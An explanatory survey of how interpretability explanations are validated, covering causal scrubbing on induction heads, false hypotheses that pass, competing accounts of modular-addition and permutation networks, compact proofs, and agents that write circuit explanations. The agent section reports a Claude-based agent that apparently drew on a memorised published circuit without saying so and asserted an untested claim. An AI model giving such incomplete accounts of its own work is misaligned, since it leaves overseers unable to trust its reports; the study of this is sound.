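The second application tested the standard account of induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict the token that followed it. In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the Redwood team studied a language model with two layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. The team identified two induction heads in the second layer and a head in the first layer that mostly attends to the previous token. They tested the model on web text, at tokens where induction is often useful.

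The normal loss on this text was 0.160. When the researchers ran only the induction heads on an unrelated text, it rose to 0.213. They used this figure as the zero point instead of shuffled answers:

recovered loss = (0.213 − scrubbed loss) ÷ (0.213 − 0.160)

The percentages therefore can't be compared with those for the bracket checker. Here they concern only what the induction heads contribute.

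An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from earlier positions, and copies the value vectors from the positions that match. In the standard account, the query and the value come directly from the tokens, and the key comes from the previous-token head. The researchers scrubbed every other input to these vectors, first for one vector at a time and then for all three together.

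| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also allows matching on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Simplifies three of those heads and restricts the fourth | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
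| Also allows for unusual attention by the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

In every row, the joint score is within two points of the product of the other three. For the standard account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is about 0.36. Small errors in different parts of an explanation therefore compound. Someone who tested the value alone would have seen only the 90% score.

The score for the query was the main clue to what was missing. Heads in the first layer often attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads seem to have adapted to this. The induction heads also match on more than one token. When "urs" follows "Mrs D", for example, an earlier "urs" that also follows "D" is a better match than one that doesn't.

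Three first-layer heads caused a different problem because they attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Their attention in a particular text therefore looks nothing like their average attention, which the researchers had been using. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head intact raised the score to 91%, but left the hypothesis with no claim about what the four heads do. The researchers then treated the three heads as if they attended only to the current token, since copying from an identical token has the same effect, and again restricted the previous-token head to its average attention. This more specific hypothesis scored 86%.

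Finally, they found that the previous-token head doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", it skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". Sorting positions into typical and atypical brought the score to 89%, although the researchers call this rule "clearly somewhat wrong". Their final hypothesis also describes which routes the information takes in much more detail than what the heads compute from it.

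The standard account was incomplete rather than false, and the people who proposed it seem to have known this. The Redwood researchers asked some of those who had written about induction heads in 2022 to guess how the account would score, and their guesses were roughly right. Readers who took a teaching example as a full description were at greater risk of premature closure. Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, later wrote that induction heads "are not the simple circuit which many people claimed".

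### How false hypotheses pass

A hypothesis that fails the test must be wrong or incomplete, because it implied that the replacements would not hurt the model's performance. Passing is much weaker evidence that a hypothesis is correct. Scheurer and colleagues examined this in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023), using small artificial programs whose workings they knew.

The method did well in their first experiment. A program added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers tested 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. The correct hypothesis had a loss of 0, and the loss generally rose with the number of steps a hypothesis got wrong.

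But errors can cancel. In another experiment, a program had to add up a list of numbers whose last item was always 1 or −1. It did so but then wrongly added 2, so its error was always 2. The false hypothesis was that the program ignores the last item, which allows scrubbing to replace that item at random:

- In half of cases the replacement is the same number, and the error stays at 2.
- In a quarter, −1 replaces 1. This lowers the total by 2, which corrects the mistake, and the error is 0.
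- In a quarter, 1 replaces −1, and the error is 4.

The average error is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 2, the same as before, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs instead of the average, which would show that the hypothesis is false. They expect cancellation to be more likely when the network performs poorly, because a replacement can't improve the answers of a perfect network.

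Comparing the scrubbed network's outputs with the original outputs would also catch this case. One of the method's developers answered a similar suggestion with the example of a network that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x). An explanation that includes only the first term reproduces every output but omits the other two terms. The developers also preferred average loss because matching every output would require them to explain random noise in the network.

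A false hypothesis can even make a network look better than it is. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* describes a game in which a network can either guess an effectively random bit or answer "I don't know", which scores 0. In easy rounds, a right guess gains 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess gains 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The best strategy is to guess in easy rounds and answer "I don't know" in hard ones, which averages 0.25 points per round if there are equally many of each kind.

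Suppose someone claims that this network gives the correct answer in hard rounds. Scrubbing may then replace a hard round with an easy one in which the network happened to guess the answer that the hard round needs. This occurs half the time, so the scrubbed network averages 5 points in hard rounds. Its average in easy rounds drops from 0.5 to 0.25, but its overall average rises to about 2.6 because the replacements allowed by the false hypothesis supply correct answers. An improvement this large would make most people suspicious, but a smaller one could hide a loss elsewhere.

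When the researchers split up the input to the bracket checker's horizon head at each position and sampled the pieces from different sequences, the score rose from 77% to as much as 84%, because mixing the pieces averaged out some misleading signals. They concluded that the improvement was not legitimate, because the same hypothesis also allowed them to sample the pieces together, which brought the score back to 77%.

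Hypotheses can also pass because they claim very little. Treating the entire bracket checker as one node that represents "balanced or not" recovers 100% of the loss, more than any of the informative hypotheses. Similarly, a node that represents "sorts the list" fits any sorting method. To test whether a network uses a particular method, a researcher has to give each of the method's intermediate steps its own node. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows how specific the hypothesis was.

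Even specific hypotheses can both pass if their features coincide in the data. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet", the subject is also the first noun, so a hypothesis about a plural subject allows exactly the same replacements as one about a plural first noun. Neither scrubbing nor patching can distinguish them. Scrubbing also requires the dataset to contain suitable replacements. Redwood Research gives the example of a hypothesis about a text with a particular name at several exact positions, which no other text in the dataset may match. Continuous quantities cause the same problem because the standard method requires exactly equal values.

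The developers proposed letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis. If some addition changes the score a lot, the original left out something important. This would handle their known counterexamples, including the guessing game, but they had not worked out what to do when the adversary divides the network in a way that conflicts with the original hypothesis.

Finally, scrubbing can take a lot of compute, because the algorithm follows every path from the output back to the input, and the number of paths can grow exponentially. If a hypothesis has ten important components in each of six layers, and each component reads from all ten in the layer before, there are a million paths.

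### Whether researchers still use it

Some researchers thought from the beginning that causal scrubbing was too strict a test of whether a circuit is legitimate. Its developers replied that the test only makes replacements that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true. This is correct, but it doesn't show how bad a middling score is. One of the developers later regretted thinking they knew how to interpret the numbers, and said that 95% would have been reassuring but lower scores might mean anything from "good enough" to useless.

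Redwood Research abandoned interpretability a few months after publishing the method. In a later review, Shlegeris wrote that few people had built on it because it is tedious to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and the field is not very focused on checking whether explanations are faithful. Another researcher replied that people had used it with some success on very small models, and that an explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

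By 2025 and 2026, causal scrubbing had become more of a reference point than a routine test. Geiger (2025) includes it in a general theory of causal abstraction, along with activation patching and distributed alignment search. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, still lists it and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate a causal claim. Scrubbing tests only whether the output is preserved under changes that should not matter, while interchange interventions can also test whether the output changes as predicted when a variable takes a new value.

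*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained with most of their weights at zero to make them easier to understand. The researchers drew heavily on causal scrubbing but found that their circuits did not fully meet its standard. Even one of its two requirements was much harder to satisfy than a mean-ablation test, so they used mean ablation and left full scrubbing to future work. They were open about this, but they chose the easier test after their circuits fell short on causal scrubbing.

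The usual check on a circuit is now to ablate the components outside it. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, describes this as the final step in judging a circuit, and benchmarks combine the resulting scores across tasks. This makes methods easier to compare, but the scores don't depend on what anyone says the components represent, which is the problem scrubbing was meant to solve. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) instead trains transformers on data from a process that the experimenters specify exactly, so they can compare a proposed description of the network's internal states with a known answer.

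Shlegeris came to favour judging interpretability methods by whether they help with a practical task. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They collected unexpected behaviours of language models and asked AI agents to predict how edits to the prompt would change them. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that had only the transcript. Such a test is hard to pass with an empty explanation, but it can't distinguish between mechanisms that predict the same response to every edit.

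## Three explanations of networks that multiply permutations

Three teams studied nearly identical small networks trained to combine reorderings of five items, and each team explained them differently. Small networks trained on a mathematical task ought to be the easiest to explain, since researchers know every possible input and every right answer. A similar disagreement had already arisen over a simpler task, modular addition.

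### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In early 2023, Nanda and colleagues reported that a small transformer did it by placing the numbers on a circle, adding the two angles and reading off the result. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, this "clock" algorithm gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the right answer.

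Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks sometimes average the two points instead. On a clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies on the line that joins 0.5 and 6.5, and doubling either number gives 1. This "pizza" algorithm has a weakness, because opposite numbers such as 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, which lies on every line. Its score is therefore smaller for numbers that are far apart:

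|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both algorithms can produce the right answer, but only the pizza algorithm makes the right answer's score depend on the distance between a and b. Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in a network with fixed attention that added numbers modulo 59. They then isolated the network's circles one at a time and compared each circle's scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. Someone who had only the clock formula might have accepted it and dismissed the remaining variance as noise.

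The networks make up for the weakness by using several circles with different spacings. The pizza network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. It compares this algorithm with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime number like 59 can't be split into smaller factors, so the paper proposes an approximate version. Each neuron responds to a cluster of neighboring numbers on one of the circles, and several circles together identify the answer.

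This explanation fits networks of one to four layers, and the number of circles grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as predicted. It is compatible with the earlier finding because it describes what the two algorithms have in common. But it leaves out their differences, including which sums a network gets wrong when a researcher removes some of its circles.

### Reorderings, representations and cosets

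The harder task is to combine two reorderings, or permutations, of five items. Suppose b swaps the items in places 1 and 2, and a moves every item one place to the right and the last item to the front. Doing b and then a, written ab, moves the item in place 1 to place 2 and then to place 3. Doing a first moves the same item to place 2 and then back to place 1, so the order matters.

Five items have 120 possible reorderings. They form a group, which means that combining any two gives another member of the collection, one member changes nothing, and every member has another that reverses it. The network receives a and b and must choose ab from all 120, so there are 14,400 possible questions. Its hidden layer typically has 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b, and applies ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into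 zero:

neuron's output = ReLU(L(a) + R(b))

Each possible answer then gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs plus a constant.

A representation assigns a matrix, or square grid of numbers, to every reordering so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined reordering. The simplest useful one, the sign, assigns 1 to reorderings made from an even number of swaps and −1 to those made from an odd number. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Both are irreducible, meaning they do not split into smaller representations.

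A subgroup is a smaller group inside the larger one, such as the 24 reorderings that leave the item in place 5 where it is. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed reordering gives a coset, such as the set of all reorderings that move the item from place 5 to place 1.

### The representation account

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network works with representations. Writing ρ(a) for the matrix assigned to a, they described three steps:

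1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate c, multiply ρ(ab) by the matrix for the reverse of c and add up the numbers on the diagonal.

The sum in the third step is called a character. It is highest when c = ab, because c's reverse then cancels ab exactly.

They supported this with four kinds of evidence from one network:

- **Scores.** The characters of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. Replacing the scores with this approximation lowered the loss by 70%.
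- **Lookup tables.** The numbers that the network stores for each input could have varied in 120 independent directions. They used 17, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix.
- **Hidden neurons.** The entries of ρ(ab) could be recovered almost perfectly from the hidden layer by taking weighted sums.
- **Ablation.** Removing the standard representation's ρ(ab) from the hidden layer raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, while guessing at random gives 4.79. Removing ρ(a) and ρ(b) changed nothing.

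Chughtai and colleagues then found similar patterns in networks trained on seven different groups, and concluded that all of them used this algorithm.

The four kinds of evidence are less independent than they look. If the scores follow the character formula, each entry of ρ(ab) is a weighted sum of the 120 scores, and each score is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons, plus a constant. One can therefore recover ρ(ab) from the hidden layer, and removing it will ruin the answers, however the network computes its scores. So the third and fourth findings follow largely from the first. The claim that the neurons multiply matrices needed separate evidence, but Chughtai and colleagues explained how neurons might do this for only one case, the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number.

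### The coset account

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. They looked at the neurons' inputs before ReLU and noticed that each neuron's L and R took only a few distinct values and were nearly constant within the cosets of some subgroup.

The simplest case is a neuron that helps to detect the sign. Its left input is the sign of a, and its right input is minus the sign of b:

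| a | b | Sum of inputs | Output | ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Odd | Odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | Odd |

The neuron is active only when a is even and b is odd. A second neuron with the opposite signs is active only when a is odd and b is even, so one of the two is active exactly when ab is odd. The representation and coset accounts agree here, since multiplying 1s and −1s is the same as tracking even and odd.

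They differ over the other neurons. One of Stander and colleagues' examples tests whether ab moves the item from place 5 to place 1. Suppose b moves that item to place k, and a moves whatever is in place j to place 1. The item ends up in place 1 exactly when j = k. The neuron's inputs are

L = 6 − 2j and R = 2k − 6, so L + R = 2(k − j)

The sum is zero only when ab makes the move, so the neuron is active only when ab does not. ReLU also outputs zero when k is less than j, but another neuron with the signs reversed can cover those cases. There are 25 moves from one place to another, and ruling out the wrong ones identifies ab without multiplying any matrices.

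To measure how closely a neuron follows the cosets of a subgroup, Stander and colleagues calculated

sum of the variances within each coset ÷ total variance

A neuron with random values would score about 2 or more on any subgroup of useful size. In 228 networks that combined reorderings of five or six items, over 99.2% of neurons scored below 1 on their best subgroup, and most of those scored below 0.000001. Removing the neurons that scored 1 or more did not change accuracy in 126 of the 128 five-item networks.

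Stander and colleagues argue that cosets explain most of the evidence for the representation account. For the standard representation, the match with the scores is exact, because the character for a candidate c equals the number of items that c and ab put in the same place, minus one. In the example above, ab and ba agree about the items from places 3 and 4, so ba scores 1, while the right answer scores 4. A network that counts shared cosets also counts these agreements, so even a close match between the scores and the formula isn't evidence for one account over the other.

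The ablations don't distinguish the accounts either, because both predict that the same weights matter. Stander and colleagues could not reproduce the other two findings. Apart from the sign, they found no evidence of lookup tables for matrices or of the hidden layer multiplying them. They agreed that the weights concentrate on particular representations, but attributed this to the cosets.

Stander and colleagues also tested their account with interventions. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which turns −2 into 2 instead of 0, the average loss fell from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account predicts an improvement, because a neuron no longer outputs zero in half the cases where it should be active. They called this a "very strange property" that the representation account does not predict. They wrote that they became confident in their mechanism only after these experiments.

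### An account that combines the two

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found structure that both earlier teams had missed. They agree that each neuron uses a single representation and that its inputs are nearly constant on cosets, but they add that the representation's matrices permute a small set of learned vectors. (This Wu is not the one who defended distributed alignment search.)

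For reorderings of four items, these vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron. Each reordering corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the corners. For five items, the standard representation rearranges five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions in the same way.

Each neuron is assigned two of these vectors, which may be the same one. In the five-item case, that amounts to one of the 25 moves. The network also has a fixed direction, and measuring how far each vector extends along it gives five numbers, which I will call heights here only in the sense of "height along that direction". In the previous example, the heights of places 1 to 5 are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron computes

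ReLU(height of place j − height of place k)

which gives the same value, 2(k − j), as before.

Wu and colleagues add an account of how the neurons work together. They say that all the neurons in such a circuit use the same heights, every one of the 25 moves has a neuron, and the moves carry equal weight. An active neuron lowers the scores of the candidates that make its move, relative to all other candidates. The effects of the 25 neurons add up to a penalty for each candidate, and the network picks the candidate with the smallest penalty.

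Take the earlier example, where the right answer is ab, and consider the wrong candidate ba. The reordering b puts each item in some place. For ba to be right, a would have had to find the item in a different place in three of the five cases:

| Item from place | Place after b | Place needed for ba | Difference in height | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | −4 − 2 = −6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 − 4 = −2 | 0 |
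| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 − (−4) = 8 | 8 |
| Total | | | 0 | 8 |

The candidate ba gets a penalty of 8. The right answer gets 0, because every item is in the correct place. The differences always add up to zero, since both columns of places contain the same five heights. If no two heights are equal, a wrong candidate therefore has at least one positive difference, so it always gets a penalty.

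The two earlier accounts explain less. The representation account doesn't explain how ReLU produces a matrix product. The coset account explains when a neuron's inputs cancel, but many choices of L and R would cancel in the same cases and still give poor answers. It also leaves the output weights mostly unspecified and ignores the constants added to the scores.

Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input has the structure they describe exactly when it uses a single representation and is constant on cosets. For a single neuron's input, the two earlier observations together are therefore equivalent to the new one. Neither earlier team had described how a neuron's inputs relate to its output weights, or how neurons relate to one another.

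The new account also helps explain why networks in a 2023 study by Chughtai and colleagues learned the standard representation more often than sign-standard, which has the same dimension. The standard representation can shuffle a set of just five vectors, while sign-standard needs at least ten. A complete circuit therefore takes 5² = 25 neurons for the standard representation and 10² = 100 for sign-standard. The six-dimensional representation would take 20² = 400, more than the network has, and no network in the 2023 study learned it.

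Wu and colleagues report that this ranking matches the order of the learning frequencies. It predicts their size less well. For example, Chughtai and colleagues described sign-standard and two five-dimensional representations as about equally common, although complete circuits for them would take 100, 36 and 144 neurons.

### Interventions that also fit another algorithm

Wu and colleagues then repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups are the whole group and the one that contains only zero, so the networks cannot be using the coset algorithm. The table shows averages over 128 networks for each task.

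| Intervention | Accuracy, reorderings | Loss, reorderings | Accuracy, addition | Loss, addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Exchange the left and right inputs' tables | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Reverse the sign of the left input only | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
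| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

The addition networks had a higher loss before any intervention because they trained for less time, so the sizes of the effects aren't comparable. But every intervention had the same kind of effect on both tasks. The results that had made Stander and colleagues confident would have come out much the same if the coset account had been false.

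Even the absolute-value result has a more general explanation. ReLU is half the sum of a number and its absolute value:

ReLU(x) = (x + |x|) ÷ 2

In the table for ba, the differences add up to zero, so the x part contributes nothing and the penalty is half the sum of the absolute values, (6 + 2 + 8) ÷ 2 = 8. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value doubles every penalty, so a network that is already right becomes more confident and its loss falls.

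The size of the drop in loss also fits this explanation. When the loss is tiny, doubling the gaps between scores roughly squares it. Squaring 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ gives 3.9 × 10⁻¹², and the result should be even lower if several wrong answers share the remaining probability. For the addition networks, squaring 0.0711 gives 0.0051, close to the measured 0.0045. These are averages over many networks, so the agreement is only rough.

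The interventions were still worth doing, because the coset account would have been hard to defend if reversing both signs had ruined the networks' performance. Wu and colleagues say such interventions can be strong evidence against an explanation but are weaker evidence for one.

A defender of cosets could reply that addition networks use the approximate cosets that McCracken and colleagues describe, which would explain why the interventions work on both tasks. But this would change the claim, since Stander and colleagues described exact cosets of real subgroups, and the interventions would still not show which version is right. McCracken and colleagues treat the coset account of permutation networks as established, and conjecture that exact or approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group. The evidence that neurons follow cosets is strong enough to support this conjecture.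 However, they overstate the coset results when they say these refuted the representation account, because the combined account keeps the representations and rejects only the unexplained matrix multiplication.

### Proofs of accuracy as a test

To test the explanations more strictly, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, a method that Gross and colleagues had introduced in 2024. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. A program called a verifier receives the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and works as follows:

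1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, calculate a lower bound on the idealized network's margin, which is the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong one.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's weights could shrink that gap.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible error.

For example, if the idealized margin is 6 and the error is at most 4, the real network must be right. If the error could be as large as 7, the network may well be right, but the verifier doesn't count that pair. A false explanation can therefore lower the guaranteed accuracy but can never raise it above the true accuracy.

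The explanation saves time in the second step. In the combined account, the penalties depend only on how a candidate differs from the right answer, so the idealized margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs and the verifier calculates it only once. Trying every input takes a number of steps proportional to the number of neurons times 120³, while the verifier takes a number proportional to the number of neurons times 120².

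Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on reorderings of five items and compared the methods:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Combined account, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Combined account, the 55% of networks it fits | 91.7% | – |
| Coset account | 0% | – |

The accuracy guaranteed by the verifier averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and almost nothing for about half. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. In some, the neurons did not have the same heights, and these networks also tended to have a higher loss and larger weights. In others, some of the moves had no neuron. Leaving out networks with either fault gives the figure of 91.7%.

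That figure shows that the explanation works well where its conditions hold, but 50.4% better indicates how much it explains in general. The same two faults affected 48% of networks trained on reorderings of four items and 78% of those trained on the even reorderings of five.

All 100 networks used single representations and followed cosets, including the 45 that the combined account does not fit. A researcher who checked only those two properties might have concluded that the account fit every network. Wu and colleagues found the exceptions because their proofs failed on those networks.

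The time saving matters mainly as a measure of how much an explanation simplifies the network. It doesn't include the time needed to find the explanation. The researchers ran the least reliable step several times for each network and kept the version that gave the best guarantee. This can't produce a false guarantee, but it makes the whole process take longer than 0.75 seconds. They also tried to bound the networks' loss, which reflects confidence as well as accuracy, but got no meaningful result.

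### What a failed guarantee means

The coset account's score of 0% is weak evidence against the account. A verifier has to use the worst case for everything an explanation leaves unspecified. The coset account leaves a lot unspecified, so the possible error exceeded the margin even though the idealized networks had margins above zero. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary, and that turning an informal explanation into a verifier is itself an informal step.

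Wu and colleagues also wrote the verifier for the rival coset account themselves, and a supporter of that account might have written a better one. They made some allowance for the account by training separate networks without the added constants it ignores, but the verifier still guaranteed 0% accuracy. This result shows only that the account, as they formalized it, is too incomplete to guarantee any accuracy. Their own measurements show that the neurons do follow cosets.

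A high guarantee is much stronger evidence, because the verifier compares the real weights with those of the idealized network. An idealized network that produced the same answers by a different method would normally have quite different weights, so the possible error would be too large for a high guarantee. The test is therefore more demanding than comparing outputs or causal scrubbing, but it can't distinguish between two descriptions of the same weights.

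### Theory from 2026

In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since explained mathematically why some of this structure appears. They studied a network with one hidden layer that learns to combine the members of any finite group. They proved that, from a random start, each neuron almost certainly settles on a single representation, together with its mirror image if it has one. The matrices that describe the neuron's weights also become rank-one, which means that two lists of numbers determine each matrix (two lists of four for a 4 × 4 matrix).

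Wu and colleagues had measured the same pattern in trained networks, along with a similar relation between the input and output weights, so the theorem supports their description of individual neurons. But it applies to a simplified network that squares its inputs instead of applying ReLU, is trained on every possible pair, and follows an approximation that holds while its scores are small. He and colleagues proved that the neurons together give the right answers for groups in which order doesn't matter, but they rely on experiments for other groups.

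In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) extended the task to longer sequences and showed that a similar network learns one representation at a time when it starts from very small weights. The proof assumes that each neuron stays tied to the same representation while its strength changes, which held approximately in experiments. Marchetti and colleagues describe their rank-one result as essentially equivalent to Wu and colleagues' main claim.

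That goes too far, because a rank-one matrix can come from any two lists of numbers, whereas Wu and colleagues found that the network's vectors belong to a small set that the group shuffles. This is why a neuron takes only a few distinct values and follows cosets. Neither theorem requires the vectors to belong to such a set, so the theory explains the representation part of the account better than the coset part.

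The theories also differ on which representations a network will favour. He and colleagues found that larger representations took up more neurons in a very wide network, because random initialization gives them more weight. Marchetti and colleagues predict that smaller ones tend to come first, increasingly so as sequences get longer. Wu and colleagues' ranking depends on the size of the set of vectors. These claims concern different quantities and different kinds of network, so all three could be true. Training ReLU networks of increasing width on the same group would show whether the small sets of vectors persist when neurons are plentiful, or appear only because a narrow network has few neurons.

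## AI agents that write circuit explanations

The competing explanations of permutation networks came from three research teams over about two years. Researchers now give some of this work to agents, language models that can run experiments, read the results and choose what to try next. Agents could make premature closure rarer by testing alternatives that people have no time for, but they could also make it more common by producing convincing explanations that nobody checks.

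### How an agent explains a circuit

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on the language model Claude Opus 4.1. It doesn't search for the circuit. The researchers tell it which components belong to the circuit and give it example prompts and some tools. With these it can look up where a head attends, patch activations, and use the logit lens, which converts a component's output into scores for possible next tokens. The agent studies one component at a time:

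1. It reads the latest results.
2. It proposes several hypotheses about what the component does.
3. It designs experiments to choose between them, often with new prompts, and states the purpose of each.
4. Separate software runs the experiments and returns the results.

The loop ends when the agent writes a final description, after an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then groups components with similar descriptions.

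In one example, the agent studied a name mover head in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit. In the first results, the head put 81% to 87% of its attention on the right name. The agent suggested several explanations, including that the head finds the recipient of a gift, finds whichever person isn't acting, or picks the first name mentioned. It then sensibly tested rival explanations by trying sentences with other verbs ("Sarah talked to"), reversing the names and adding a third person.

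The agent was less careful in its conclusion. It described the head as identifying human recipients, but added that the head carries structural information rather than the identity of the name. The second claim conflicts with the published evidence that the head copies names, and fits poorly with the agent's own finding that the head's output strongly favoured the name it attended to. The agent also wrote that the specialization "makes evolutionary sense", which it had not tested.

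### Agreement with published explanations

Haklay and colleagues compared the agent's descriptions with those of human experts on six tasks. They left out the eight backup heads of the original indirect-object circuit.

| Task | Model | Components | Published roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
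| Completing an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Recalling an object's colour | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Recalling what is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

Another model, GPT-5, read each description and picked the published role it fitted best. The agent seemed competitive with the experts, though it seldom matched them perfectly. A simpler system did about as well. It had Claude write a description from a fixed set of results, with no further experiments. The agent's 6,382 tool calls therefore did not consistently improve its performance on this measure.

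The test is also easier than it sounds, because GPT-5 only had to choose among two to seven roles. In the year task, all four MLPs have one role and all eight heads have the other, so anyone who knew which components were MLPs could assign every role correctly. The flawed description of the name mover would probably also count as a match.

The experts' answers may be incomplete. Earlier researchers had labelled one Pythia head a "previous-token" head, but the agent did not consistently find that pattern in its experiments. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head may still follow the pattern more closely in indirect-object sentences, but the label is too simple as a general description.

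In the published account of the box task, 40 attention heads fetch the correct object. But only 12 of them attended most strongly to that object in more than half of 500 examples, and one did so in just 2%. An agent that accurately described a head like that one could lose marks for disagreeing with the paper.

An agent can also match a published explanation by remembering it. When the researchers asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any results, it named all three name movers, all four S-inhibition heads and all four induction heads by layer and number. It also listed two duplicate-token heads that are not in the published group. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered parts of the circuit. Claude had not mentioned recognizing the task during the experiment, and most of its descriptions used different terms from the paper, so a reader could easily have missed that it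 knew the circuit. For the box task, Claude said it didn't know the published circuit but guessed a broadly similar mechanism.

To find out whether the systems used the evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with shuffled versions of themselves:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy on the indirect-object task hardly changed at moderate noise levels but fell substantially when α was above 0.7, so memory alone can't explain the scores. The stability at lower levels is harder to interpret, because Claude could have relied partly on memory or recovered the pattern by comparing many prompts. For example, if a head puts 87% of its attention on the right name, noise at α = 0.7 leaves about 26% there and moves about 61% to another token. A single result would be misleading, but over many prompts the right name would keep appearing while the other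 token changed.

### Swapping heads instead of asking experts

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The researchers swapped the weights that determine where the two heads attend and, separately, the weights that determine what they write. They measured how much each swap changed the next-token probabilities, then averaged the two changes to get a distance between the heads.

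They then scored each grouping of heads by its silhouette. If a is a head's average distance from the others in its group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group, the head's score is

(b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3 scores 0.33. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives average scores for five tasks and omits the year task, where all the heads have the same published role.

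| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Without further experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than chance but mostly worse than the experts. In four tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the published ones, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.74, but in Pythia the correlation was only 0.03.

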